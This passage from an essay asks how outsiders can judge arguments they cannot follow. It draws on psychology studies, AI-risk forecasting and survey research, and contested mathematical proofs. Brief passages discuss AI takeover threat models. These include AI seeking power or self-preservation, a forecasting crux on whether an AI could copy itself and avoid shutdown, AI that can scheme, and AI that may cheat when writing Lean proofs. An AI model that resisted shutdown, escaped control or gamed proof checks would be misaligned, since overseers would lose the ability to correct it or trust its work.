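- A market. Two groups of nine traded assets whose value depended on the first group's predictions, so a trader who misjudged those predictions would tend to lose money. Their bias was about half as large.

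The groups were small, and the difference between the market and the other conditions was statistically significant for only three of the eight companies. Camerer and colleagues think the market helped because the less biased traders acted slightly more often and so influenced the others. These traders also seemed to know they were less biased. When the researchers asked traders afterwards to rank themselves, their answers matched their actual ranks fairly well.

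This is discouraging for a researcher who hopes to explain better by trying harder. It is a little more encouraging for the field as a whole, because people who are good at predicting what outsiders will miss may know that they are, and could do more of the explaining. But alignment researchers get no feedback like the dividend that showed traders at the end of each round how wrong they had been. A writer whose readers quietly give up never finds out where those readers got lost. Camerer and colleagues also point out that the curse does a second kind of harm, because experts who think their knowledge is already widely shared see less need to pass it on.

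### Thinking you know how something works

People misjudge their own understanding even when nobody is talking to them. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil showed this in a 2002 study, which *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes in detail.

1. They taught people to rate their understanding on a scale from 1 to 7, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
2. The participants rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as zippers and can openers.
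3. They wrote a step-by-step explanation of four of them, in which each step had to cause the next.
4. They answered a question that required them to know the mechanism, then read an expert's explanation.
5. They rated their understanding again.

People rated their own understanding lower after they had tried to write the explanation. Rozenblit and Keil called the initial overconfidence the "illusion of explanatory depth". People overestimated their grasp of causes more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

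One of the experiments had only 16 participants, all Yale students, according to Akarinohon's *Illusion of explanatory depth*. But other researchers have since found the illusion in adults with and without expertise, and *Knowing the limits of one's understanding* (Mills and Keil, 2004) studied it in children. The illusion is therefore much better supported than the tapping study's result.

People overrate their understanding most when they claim to know how something works, rather than how to do something. An experienced honey collector who says "I know how to find honey" is probably a fair judge of that, because they have had the chance to learn from their mistakes. Someone who says "I understand why advanced AI would seek power" is making a claim about causes, and has little chance to test it by trying.

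*Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people may feel they understand a thing partly because they confuse knowing what it does with knowing how it does it. Someone who can work a zipper feels that they understand zippers. Similarly, a reader who can say that capable AI systems will act like expected-utility maximisers, and what would follow if they did, may feel that they understand the theory. Ngo avoided this mistake, since he could summarise Yudkowsky's conclusion to Soares's satisfaction but knew that he did not understand the reasons for it.

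Keil (2010), in *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, argues that scientists' understanding may also be patchy, and that science works because they learn to draw on what other people understand. Relying on others is sensible, but it can make someone else's explanation feel like one's own. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* adds that trust in an authority could strengthen the illusion, since people may assume that the authority has given them a deep explanation when it was shallow. A member of a close research community could easily feel that they understand an argument mainly because they are confident that its author does.

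### Taking obscurity for depth

Listeners may not notice when a talk makes no sense. In 1973 Donald Naftulin, John Ware and Frank Donnelly reported that they had hired an actor, introduced him as an expert called "Dr Fox", and had him give a funny, engaging but nonsensical lecture on game theory and the education of doctors. According to Kurtz (2014), in *Reevaluating ‘Dr. Fox Effect,’ Study Finds Students Can Spot a Nonsensical Lesson*, three audiences of psychiatrists, psychologists, social work educators and educational administrators gave him extremely favourable ratings, and nine people said they had read his publications.

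The original Doctor Fox study had no control group, and the audience could only answer yes or no. In *The Doctor Fox research (1973) rerevisited* (2014), Eyal Peer and Elisha Babad showed the original film to several samples of students and tried to make the effect go away. They left out the flattering introduction, reversed the wording of the questions, warned students about the tendency to agree with any statement, and showed the film to a class that had studied game theory. The students still rated Dr Fox highly. Peer and Babad also asked whether the students had learned anything, which the original researchers hadn't done, and almost all of them said no.

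So the ratings replicated, but their most famous interpretation did not. People enjoyed the lecture but didn't believe it had taught them anything. Evaluators should therefore ask themselves what they now know that they didn't know before, separately from whether the speaker was impressive. This question won't catch every failure to understand, because although Dr Fox's students noticed they had learned nothing, the Chinese listeners had picked a definite meaning, often the wrong one, and felt they had understood.

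Listeners also can't treat an engaging manner as a sign that a lecture is empty. In *The Dr. Fox effect*, Ware and Williams showed each of 207 students one of six lectures, which differed in how much they covered and how "seductive" the delivery was, then gave them a 26-question test. Students scored higher after lectures with more content, and also after those with more seductive delivery.

Kurtz reports that another researcher wrote to 70 people who had cited the original study, and that only five of the 48 who replied had watched the film. Babad had also cited the study without watching the film. When he did watch it, he changed his mind about the study and decided to repeat it.

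#### The nonsense maths effect

Kimmo Eriksson, who moved from pure mathematics into social science, suspected that his new colleagues were too impressed by equations. For *The nonsense math effect* (2012), he asked 200 people with postgraduate degrees to rate the quality of two pieces of research from their abstracts, on a scale from 0 to 100. One abstract was about food sharing among foragers and the other about how a criminal record affects job applications. He chose one abstract at random and added a sentence, taken from a paper unrelated to either subject, that introduced a mathematical model and gave an equation.

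| Field of degree | People | Average advantage of the abstract with the equation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 points |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 points |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 points |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 points |
| Everyone | 200 | 4.7 points |

The overall effect is fairly small, about a fifth of a standard deviation, and the results for medicine and for mathematics, science and technology could easily be due to chance. The effect was at least as strong among people who had read more than 100 research reports as among those who had read fewer. Eriksson recruited participants online and relied on what they said about their degrees. He cautions that something other than mathematical training might explain the difference between fields. Nobody seems to have published a direct replication.

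Related experiments on neuroscience explanations give his result some support. Eriksson cites earlier work in which irrelevant facts about the brain made explanations of behaviour more satisfying to people without training in neuroscience, but not to neuroscientists. Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, in *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment*, also found that such facts raised ratings mostly among people with less expertise. The evidence is weaker for the broader claim that people prefer any explanation that refers to a more fundamental science. FORRT's *The seductive allure is a reductive allure*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists one attempt to replicate that finding, which failed.

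The people most impressed by the equation were probably the least able to judge it, which should worry an evaluator. If someone who has never studied decision theory respects an argument more because it mentions von Neumann and Morgenstern, they should discount that extra respect, since it is very weak evidence that the theorem supports the conclusion.

#### How a reputation for depth can grow

In *The Guru Effect*, Sperber (2010) argues that obscurity can help intellectual gurus, though it harms everyone else, because their readers too often "judge profound what they have failed to grasp". He traces this to trust. We normally interpret people on the assumption that they have something worthwhile to say, so when a respected author writes something baffling, we naturally conclude that the thought must be difficult rather than absent.

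Sperber argues that this can escalate across a whole population of readers. Suppose two people admire an obscure book because they trust its author. Eight more see that clever people admire it, try hard to find a meaning that justifies its reputation, and praise it too. A newcomer now sees ten admirers, but at most two of them formed an opinion independently, and those two may not have understood the book either. This can happen even if everyone involved, including the author, is honest.

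This account explains a familiar pattern rather than reporting an experimental result. Readers also give the same trust to authors who deserve it. Physicists who struggled with Einstein's papers, for example, were right to assume that the papers were worth the effort. Still, evaluators should find out how many of an argument's admirers can explain it, since a count of admirers may include many who admire it because others do.

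### How much should a failure or a feeling count?

Newton's result gives a rough idea of how little we can infer when someone fails to get an idea across. Suppose you can't tell whether a tapper has a real song in mind or is knocking at random, and you think the two are equally likely. A listener then fails to name a tune. This happens 97.5% of the time with real songs, and we can assume that it happens every time with random knocking. The chance that there was a real song is now

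$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.975}{0.5 \times 0.975 + 0.5 \times 1} \approx 0.49.$$

The failure has barely changed anything, whereas a correct guess would have almost settled the matter.

Conversation conveys much more than knocking on a table, so failure to get an argument across should count more against it when the speaker has had hours with a patient and well-informed listener. Suppose such listeners still can't see why the conclusion follows 60% of the time when the argument is sound and 90% of the time when it isn't. One failure would then lower an evaluator's confidence that the argument is sound from 50% to 40%. These numbers are invented, but Yudkowsky's failure to convince Ngo seems to justify a similar response, with somewhat more doubt about his argument but nothing close to rejecting it.

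A feeling of insight is similarly weak evidence for an argument. The Chinese listeners thought they had understood 85% of the phrases but had understood about 44%. They were therefore wrong about nearly half of the phrases they thought they had understood, even if those included every phrase they got right. Speakers can't rely on the feeling either, because the illusion of explanatory depth also affects experts.

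Asking people to write out the steps is more informative. Someone who doesn't know how a zipper works will write that the slider pulls the teeth together, which only repeats what a zipper does. Someone who does will explain that the slider's channels bring the two rows together at an angle, so each tooth can hook into the gap opposite. A reader who knew nothing about zippers could tell which answer describes a mechanism.

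*Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers et al., 2023) found that people lower their rating of how well they understand one thing after trying to explain something unrelated. Trying to explain something may therefore make people more modest in general without showing them where their particular gap is. If a researcher feels less sure after writing out an argument, an evaluator can't tell from that alone whether the argument has a hole in it, so it matters that somebody reads what the researcher wrote.

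People may also keep a conclusion after discovering that they can't explain it. One group of researchers found that people took less extreme positions on political policies after trying to explain in detail how the policies worked. But Humiston notes in *Revealing the Illusion of Explanatory Depth Can Hinder Persuasion* that later studies haven't consistently replicated this.

Written steps also can't capture tacit knowledge, so a good honey collector might do badly at the exercise. And a person can write out a full explanation that is false. The inventor of a perpetual motion machine might describe every wheel and weight. But a physicist could then find the flaw in the design, which nobody can do while the inventor has only a feeling that it should work.

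## What happens when outsiders are given the missing background?

If people reject an argument only because they lack the background, learning that background should bring their views closer to those of the argument's supporters. People who already have the background should mostly agree with one another. Researchers have tested both predictions on arguments about AI risk, usually while studying something else.

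Neither result would settle the matter alone. Listeners may move towards a speaker's view out of politeness or respect without having learned anything. If they don't move, the speaker can say the listeners needed more teaching. But that excuse gets weaker with every hour of teaching, so the longest attempts are the most informative.

### Forecasters who argued for months

In June 2022, 169 people began a forecasting tournament on the biggest risks to humanity, including AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. They included specialists in these subjects and superforecasters, who are generalists with a proven record of predicting events. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI, and that four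 months of discussion hardly changed either side's views.

Participants had so many subjects to cover that they may not have learned much about any one of them. The organisers therefore ran a follow-up on AI alone in April and May 2023, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. They recruited 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics. For eight weeks, the two groups read background material, argued online and on video calls, and tried to find out why they disagreed. The figures below are medians.

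| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Who they were | 9 superforecasters, 2 AI-risk specialists | 11 AI-risk specialists |
| Hours spent | 80 | 31 |
| Chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance of AI that outperforms humans in over 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Chance that AI does severe harm to humanity within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
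| Year in which AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The gap between the two groups' estimates for 2100 shrank by about a fifth, but almost all the change came from the concerned group. If the sceptics had been missing crucial background, their estimates should have changed the most. Many participants also said their changes were unrelated to the arguments they heard during the project.

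The Forecasting Research Institute found that each group could summarise the other's arguments well. But one commenter noticed that the sceptics' summary left out the concerned group's opening point, that many things have to go right for humanity to survive and some of them seem unlikely. As Harms's example of the next hundred years showed, assuming this can make the risk look large even if each step will probably go well. The sceptics may have understood every argument they heard and still missed the most important assumption.

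#### What would have changed their minds?

The participants looked for cruxes, which are claims that would change their conclusion if they changed their minds about the claim, and they wanted questions that events would answer by 2030. One of the strongest was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. But even one of the best questions would probably close only about 5% of the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points. The Forecasting Research Institute points out that this is partly inevitable, since people who disagreed mainly about one short-term question would disagree less to begin with.

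The sceptics generally didn't find theoretical arguments persuasive, but said real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would change their minds. Ngo had asked Yudkowsky for something similar. More background wouldn't satisfy this request, because the person making it already understands the theory and wants evidence that it applies.

The groups also started from different comparisons. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, so they considered a sudden extinction unlikely. The concerned group thought about what happened to large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. Both comparisons are easy to understand, but explaining them again won't help a listener decide which one to trust.

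The concerned group was also more willing to rely on multi-step theoretical arguments. One commenter wondered whether they do this on other subjects or only for AI. Another replied that people who predict a break with the past have to argue this way, while those who expect continuity can point to history. That seems right, but it doesn't make long arguments more reliable. A third commenter thought it very telling that the arguments had not shifted the views of people the organisers had chosen for their forecasting record.

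The groups' continued disagreement may be less telling than it looks. Two groups chosen for their strong disagreement about AI might well have stayed apart even if one side's argument was excellent, because people who argue with opponents in this way often don't change each other's minds. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of scholars who had done joint research with their critics. Asked whether anyone had changed their mind, about 34% said beliefs had changed, 24% said they hadn't, and 41% said it was complicated.

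#### Were the sceptics good judges of AI?

The superforecasters' record on AI is also weaker than their general reputation suggests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked the 2022 forecasts on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. Overall, the superforecasters and the specialists were about equally accurate. But participants underestimated progress in AI, and *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the institute's summary of the results, reports that superforecasters underestimated it the most. Language models scored much higher on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading than the superforecasters had expected.

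This should make us trust the sceptics' date of 2450 less. It has less bearing on whether AI will be dangerous once it arrives, because participants in the 2023 project found that progress in many AI abilities wasn't a strong crux. A sceptic could admit being wrong about the speed of progress and still expect people to keep control of AI.

### Do people who know the concepts worry more?

Surveys offer a different way to test the predictions, by checking whether people with more background hold different views. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts what they thought about AI risk and how well they knew certain concepts. One was instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Only 21% knew it well or fairly well, while 63% had never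 heard of it or had only heard of it. (The abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of it, which exaggerates how unfamiliar it was.)

People who knew the concept better were less likely to think that others overstate catastrophic risks from AI. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. The difference was clearer for scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Among experts who knew this concept, 15% thought we could always just turn off an AI that behaved badly, compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with its premises.

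However, the same figures would appear if nobody had changed their mind. The middle and right-hand columns below show two ways that 1,000 experts could answer as Field's did. In the middle column, experts learn about scalable oversight by chance, and learning about it changes minds. In the right-hand column, experts who already doubt the off switch are more likely to study the subject, and studying it changes nothing.

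| | If learning changes opinions | If opinions decide who learns |
|---|---|---|
| Experts who learn the concept | 230 | 230 |
| How many of them trusted the off switch beforehand | 94 (41%) | 35 (15%) |
| How many of them trust it afterwards | 35 (15%) | 35 (15%) |
| How many of the other 770 trust it | 316 (41%) | 316 (41%) |

The right-hand column requires only that 30% of people who doubt the off switch learn the concept, compared with 10% of those who trust it. A survey that questions people once can't measure the row that differs between the columns.

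The sample makes a selection effect more likely. About 9% of the experts were AI safety researchers, and most of them came from one safety fellowship. They know the concepts because of their jobs, and they presumably took those jobs because they were worried. An evaluator would want to know whether the correlation holds among other researchers.

Some people may also hold an idea without knowing its name. About half of the experts agreed that advanced AI systems will develop drives towards self-preservation, but far fewer knew the term "instrumental convergence".

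#### What happens when chance decides who reads?

An experiment can separate the two explanations by randomly assigning who learns the background. Field included a small one in the survey. Each participant read one of four passages: a summary of alignment worries by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, an older warning about technology in general, a vivid account of AI's near future, or a news article that didn't mention extinction. Participants rated their agreement with nine statements before and after reading. They became slightly more concerned on average, but the change wasn't statistically significant.

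Only 87 people stayed long enough to answer the questions again, about 22 per passage, so the experiment could have missed a small or moderate effect. The reading also took less than five minutes. If the important background takes weeks to learn, a short excerpt would probably have little effect.

Longer conversations may do more. *Quantitative analysis of interviews with 97 AI researchers* (Shermohammed and Gates, 2023) reports on conversations in which Vael Gates presented arguments about AI risk, mostly to researchers who had submitted papers to machine-learning conferences. Five to six months later, 51% said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs. This figure doesn't show how large the effect was or whether it made them more worried, and there was no comparison group interviewed about something else.

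The researchers were still split over the main arguments after hearing them. Some thought developers would test AI systems and fix problems before releasing them. Others thought developers would choose an objective that didn't cause the problem. These objections dispute specific steps in the arguments, so a defender can answer them without first giving a course, even though the defender might call them beginners' objections.

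#### Which explanations do researchers like?

In a 2022 pilot study, Vael Gates and Collin Burns asked 28 machine-learning researchers to rate several introductions to AI safety. The participants preferred technical pieces by other machine-learning researchers. Several asked for empirical evidence or complained that the material was philosophical or speculative. Two of the group's least favourite pieces, by Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith, were popular among effective altruists.

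This suggests that insiders are bad at guessing which explanations will work for outsiders, as research on the curse of knowledge would predict. But a commenter pointed out that liking a text isn't the same as being persuaded by it. The researchers' favourite, a series of posts by Jacob Steinhardt, covers AI risk only briefly. Readers can rate a text highly because it explains a difficult argument well or because it leaves out the difficult part.

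### Briefing lawmakers

Politicians have much less time than researchers to learn the background. Between late 2024 and May 2025, Leticia García Martínez of the campaign group ControlAI briefed more than 70 members of the UK's parliaments and assemblies, usually for about 45 minutes. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025) reports that some 80–85% were only somewhat familiar with AI. García Martínez quotes Yudkowsky on inferential distance and advises campaigners to explain how AI systems work before saying that some of them can scheme.

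Some of the gaps were easy to find and fill. One politician assumed that a company's board would stop it from building anything too dangerous, so García Martínez recommends asking whether boards always work perfectly. Others assumed that an AI would have to be conscious or evil to deceive anyone. A speaker can discover a missing step like this in minutes by asking questions, whereas someone writing a book has to guess which steps readers are missing.

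About one in three of the lawmakers publicly supported the campaign, which calls for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems. That is impressive, especially since the campaign's statement mentions extinction, and the staffers and MPs who first saw it had warned that nobody would sign. But their support doesn't show that they could now judge the argument.

García Martínez recommends opening with a statement in which Nobel laureates, AI scientists and heads of AI companies say that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, because their claim carries more weight than the same claim from a campaigner. The post also warns against going into much detail, because lawmakers need a message they can remember and repeat. This is sensible advice for someone with 45 minutes, and lawmakers rely on experts about most subjects, but the approach depends on trust and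 does little to reduce the inferential distance.

Trust in colleagues also helped. *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2026) reports that over 100 lawmakers had signed by February 2026. The first supporters were the hardest to find, but after 40 or 50 had signed, they began introducing colleagues and the campaign spread faster. The later signatures are therefore much weaker evidence about the argument than the first, as with the later admirers of Sperber's obscure book.

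### The book and an hour of discussion

Yudkowsky and Soares wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* to make their case to readers with no background, and its online supplement covers further questions and objections. In March 2026, Soares gave a 13-minute talk on the argument at Harvard. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then spent about 35 minutes discussing it with him and raising objections, and the audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

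In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) compare how 89 audience members answered a question before and after the event. They asked how likely AI was to cause extinction or something similarly bad if companies developed it largely unimpeded. The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing about the subject.

| How much they said they already knew | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
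|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The newcomers' estimates moved towards Soares's, as expected if they had lacked background. But an hour is very little time to learn concepts that Yudkowsky spent years trying to teach. The newcomers also became much more confident in their estimates, which isn't reassuring because listeners easily overestimate their understanding. Some may have given higher estimates because a persuasive speaker had just asked them to, and no comparison group heard someone argue the opposite. Soares gave the talk and co-wrote both the book and the study, so he also had an interest in the result.

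The experts' reaction is hard to interpret because only two of them changed their answers, and the rest may have already heard the arguments. Before the event, people who knew more about the arguments didn't give significantly higher estimates than people who knew less, which is hard to reconcile with Field's correlation. However, the audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title and may have included few informed sceptics. After the event, people who knew less tended to give higher estimates.

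### When the short version is a different argument

A simplified explanation can persuade people of something that its author's better-informed allies don't believe. In one dispute on LessWrong, a critic objected to an essay that used a picture to explain why AI would be dangerous by default. One shape in the picture stood for the training data and another for the resulting AI. The essay argued that developers will probably get an AI they didn't intend, because countless AI shapes fit the data equally well. The book itself suggests that an AI's preferences might be chaotic enough to come out differently if developers trained it twice.

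The critic agreed that AI would quite probably kill everyone, and had given copies of the book to two mathematicians. But the critic pointed out that training a neural network strongly favours simple patterns, so knowing how many possible AIs fit the data is little help in predicting which one developers will get.

Suppose a program has to learn a patient's drug dose from four days of records: 2, 4, 6 and 8 milligrams. The obvious rule is that the dose on day $n$ is $2n$, but another rule fits just as well:

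$$2n + (n-1)(n-2)(n-3)(n-4).$$

The obvious rule gives 10 milligrams on day 5, and the other gives 34. A program that favours simple rules will choose 10 every time, so we can predict the fifth dose even though infinitely many rules fit the records. If the doctor wanted the dose to stay at 8, the program will make the same mistake every time, and someone could have foreseen it from the records.

In the picture, the danger comes from unpredictable training, but the critic argued that training may be quite predictable and that the danger is that developers may not know which data would produce the behaviour they want. The critic cited evidence that separately trained networks often end up with similar internal structures, and asked how companies could make chatbots useful at all if training were as unpredictable as the picture implied.

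A MIRI staff member replied that the simplest pattern could be deadly, so developers still wouldn't get the AI they wanted. The critic agreed that this could happen but thought it was beside the point. "All squares are quadrilaterals, and all rectangles are quadrilaterals, so all squares are rectangles" has true premises and a true conclusion, but the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises.

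The MIRI employee also thought that a campaign to stop dangerous AI should spend its limited time on policymakers and the public, who can respond to an appeal to intuition, rather than on sceptical experts. The critic replied, partly on practical grounds, that lawmakers who want to regulate AI need to know which training methods are dangerous, and that the two versions of the argument imply different answers.

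The dispute also makes the pessimists' argument harder to evaluate. A reader who finds the mistake in the picture may think they have refuted the pessimists after refuting only a summary of their argument. The pessimists can then truthfully say that the reader is missing context, but the reader was responding to the argument they chose to publish and can reasonably ask them to state the better one.

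### Insiders who know the argument and disagree

Several people with the relevant background have read Yudkowsky's arguments closely and rejected important parts of them. Paul Christiano, who worked on alignment at OpenAI and founded the Alignment Research Center, responded to *AGI Ruin* in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agrees that AI may well take control from humanity deliberately and permanently, and that developers must get alignment right on the first critical try. But he thinks they can learn how to do so from earlier experiments, and that Yudkowsky confuses needing to succeed on that try with being unable to learn beforehand. His objection mainly concerns the last step of the argument from money pumps to catastrophe, that people won't solve the problem in time.

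Quintin Pope, another alignment researcher, objects to the comparison between training and evolution in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023). He argues that evolution shaped how the brain learns and what it finds rewarding, and that people then acquire their values during their lives. Developers, he says, influence what an AI learns much more directly, so evolution's failure to make people care about genetic fitness is weak evidence that developers will fail too.

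Joe Carlsmith, who has written at length about the danger of power-seeking AI, questions a different inference in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025). Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training will give AI systems alien motives. Carlsmith replies that an AI with such motives could still be safe, as long as it followed instructions in the situations that mattered.

Ngo and Thornley bring the number of such critics to five, and the five object to different steps. Missing background can't easily explain their objections, since all of them know the arguments well enough to say where they think the mistake is. Their dissent is especially informative because people who find AI risk plausible are more likely to become insiders.

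Defenders can reasonably answer that insiders may disagree about the last few steps while agreeing that the danger is serious, as Christiano and Carlsmith do. In a 2023 survey cited by Kestin and Soares, AI researchers gave a median estimate of 5% for extinction or a similar disaster. Studying the arguments may raise people's estimates well above that figure, but not to Yudkowsky's near-certainty. The evidence is consistent with this, though selection could also explain why insiders worry more.

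In the dispute over the picture, the essay's author also defended the pessimists by saying that no respected expert the author knew of was confident that AI would be safe and could explain why in detail. The author thought that those who gave details were at most tentatively hopeful. This is a good answer to people who say there is nothing to worry about, but it doesn't help much against Christiano, who is also uncertain and thinks Yudkowsky should be more uncertain.

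Yudkowsky could also say that his critics have learned the arguments but not the underlying skill, and that learning the skill would take the homework he couldn't prescribe. That reply would be much stronger if he could identify the insiders who had the skill before knowing their conclusions.

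## How have evaluators handled work they could not follow?

Mathematicians also have to judge arguments that very few people can follow. They have an advantage over people judging claims about future AI, because each step of a proof either follows or doesn't, and with enough work someone can find out which. Even so, three famous proofs announced since 1998 left most experts unable to say whether they were right. Mathematicians eventually accepted two of them, but most still don't accept the third.

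### Perelman: other people filled in the details

The Poincaré conjecture of 1904 is that if you can shrink every loop in a finite three-dimensional space with no edge to a point, the space has the same basic shape as a three-dimensional sphere, the counterpart of a ball's two-dimensional surface. Between November 2002 and July 2003, Grigori Perelman posted three papers online in which he claimed to prove this and a much more general conjecture. The papers totaled fewer than 70 pages because Perelman left out a great deal that even specialists needed.

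But specialists knew where to start, because Richard Hamilton had spent two decades on Ricci flow, a process that smooths out a curved space roughly as heat spreads through metal. Perelman showed how to handle the places where the flow breaks down. In 2003 Perelman lectured on the proof in the United States and answered questions. Three separate teams then wrote out the argument at length, one of them in a book of about 500 pages. Bruce Kleiner and John Lott, another of the teams, found some mistakes and gaps but reported that they could be repaired with Perelman's own methods. By 2006 experts generally accepted the proof.

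The teams that expanded Perelman's 70 pages into 500 had to supply the missing steps themselves, which people who merely admired him couldn't have done. Even an outsider who knew no topology could therefore treat their work as much better evidence for the proof than the same number of endorsements.

### Hales: a computer checked what the referees could not

Johannes Kepler claimed in 1611 that no arrangement of equal balls is denser than the pyramid in which greengrocers stack oranges, which fills about 74% of the space. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998. It combined about 300 pages of text with far more computer calculations than anyone could check by hand. The *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, gave it to twelve referees. After several years they said they were 99% certain that the proof was correct but hadn't managed to check all the calculations. The journal published it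 in 2005.

Hales wanted more certainty than 99%. In 2003 he had started a project to rewrite the proof so that a small program could check every step, and he and his colleagues finished in 2014. Evaluators no longer had to trust Hales, the referees or the original calculations, but they did have to trust the checker.

AI systems can now do much of this rewriting. In the post *FLT* (Xena, 2026), a mathematician who had been working on a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem congratulates the AI company Anthropic on finishing one first. Anthropic's model wrote the proof in Lean, a programming language for proofs.

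In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had worked on it for about six weeks with Claude, the company's AI model. Techno-Science's *Uma IA resolve a hipótese de Riemann* (2026) says the proof is about 17 million lines long. According to Garud's *KI soll berühmtestes Problem der Mathematik gelöst haben* (2026), it would fill more than 250,000 pages if written out for people to read, and even its author doesn't fully understand it yet. Within a day, however, members of the Lean community reported that the code compiled, that it proved the original hypothesis rather than a similar statement, and that it used no unproven assumptions. If they are right, people have good reason to believe the result even though nobody has read the proof.

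A computer check can still mislead. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) argues that Lean code can be wrong, but that it shouldn't be dismissed because the software has had a serious bug and AI systems may cheat. The post recommends several tests for AI-written code. Nobody had yet run them systematically on the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026, about 45% of which came with Lean code.

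### Mochizuki: fourteen years without agreement

The abc conjecture concerns whole numbers a, b and c that have no common factor and satisfy a + b = c. Let d be the product of all the different primes that divide any of them. Usually d is larger than c. For 4 + 7 = 11, for example, d is 2 × 7 × 11 = 154. There are exceptions, such as 1 + 8 = 9, where d is only 2 × 3 = 6. The conjecture says that large exceptions are rare. For any ε > 0, however small, only finitely many triples satisfy

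$$c > d^{\,1+\varepsilon}.$$

In August 2012, Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University posted four papers, totaling more than 500 pages, in which he claimed to prove the abc conjecture. The proof relied on his own inter-universal Teichmüller theory (IUT), so readers had to learn about "Hodge theaters", "Frobenioids", "log-links" and many other new objects before they could judge it.

Three months later, the mathematician Cathy O'Neil argued in *The ABC Conjecture has not been proved* (2012) that he hadn't proved anything yet. In her view, an argument is a proof only if its author can readily convince other mathematicians, and nobody else has a duty to try to understand it. This is a reasonable rule for deciding who should do the work, but it can't be used to judge whether an argument is sound. It would also have counted against Perelman, since other people did most of the explaining for him.

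Mathematicians held workshops in 2015 and 2016 to try to understand Mochizuki's papers, but according to *easy as abc* (2022), these didn't lead them to accept his ideas. Quanta Magazine's *Titans of Mathematics Clash Over Epic Proof of ABC Conjecture* (2018) reports that between 12 and 18 people who had studied the proof in depth believed it. But the number theorist Brian Conrad said everyone who vouched for it was in Mochizuki's orbit, and nobody else would claim to be confident in it, even off the record. Another number theorist, Frank Calegari, wrote that mathematicians were reluctant to say there was a problem because they couldn't point to a definite error. Evaluators therefore went more than five years without independent support for the proof or a specific objection to it.

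#### The objection to Corollary 3.12

That changed after Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix, two experts in number theory, spent a week discussing the proof with Mochizuki in Kyoto in March 2018. Scholze and Stix concluded in *Why abc is still a conjecture* that there was no proof, and that the problem was too severe for small changes to fix. They located it in the proof of Corollary 3.12 in the third paper.

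A simplified version of that step shows what is at stake. The corollary involves a quantity q, which has to be small for the abc conjecture to hold, and a quantity D, which is supposed to limit it. Ignoring some error terms, it says that

$$-q \;\le\; \text{the average of } (jD - j^2 q) \text{ for } j = 1, 2, \dots, m.$$

For example, when m = 3, the average of j is 2 and the average of j² is 14/3, so −q ≤ 2D − (14/3)q. Rearranging gives q ≤ (6/11)D, which limits q to about half of D, the kind of limit the proof needs.

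Without the j², the inequality becomes −q ≤ 2D − q, or 0 ≤ 2D, which is true but doesn't constrain q. The proof therefore depends on whether the j² belongs there, and Scholze and Stix argued that it doesn't.

Scholze and Stix objected to how Mochizuki's proof converts between several copies of the real numbers. The conversions are a little like changing money. If you change dollars into euros, euros into pounds and pounds back into dollars, at consistent rates and with no fees, you should end up with the amount you started with. In Kyoto, Scholze and Stix drew a diagram of all the conversions and found that if Mochizuki included the factor j², a number came back multiplied by j² after one trip round. When j is 2, one dollar comes back as four. If the rates are consistent, the j² disappears and the proof's inequality is empty.

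Scholze and Stix admitted that they had radically simplified Mochizuki's theory and that someone might accuse them of throwing away the interesting part. They replied that Mochizuki had accepted some of the simplifications and, in a week of discussion, had not convinced them that the others were illegitimate. They also said he had agreed that they understood the deeper mathematics well.

#### Mochizuki's reply

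Scholze and Stix put this objection to Mochizuki at the end of the fourth day. The next day, he answered that the conversions do agree once you allow for a "blurring" built into the theory. Scholze and Stix thought the blurring needed would be so large that the inequality would again establish nothing. In the money example, Mochizuki would be explaining the extra three dollars by saying that all the amounts were approximate, but amounts that vague couldn't put a useful limit on anything.

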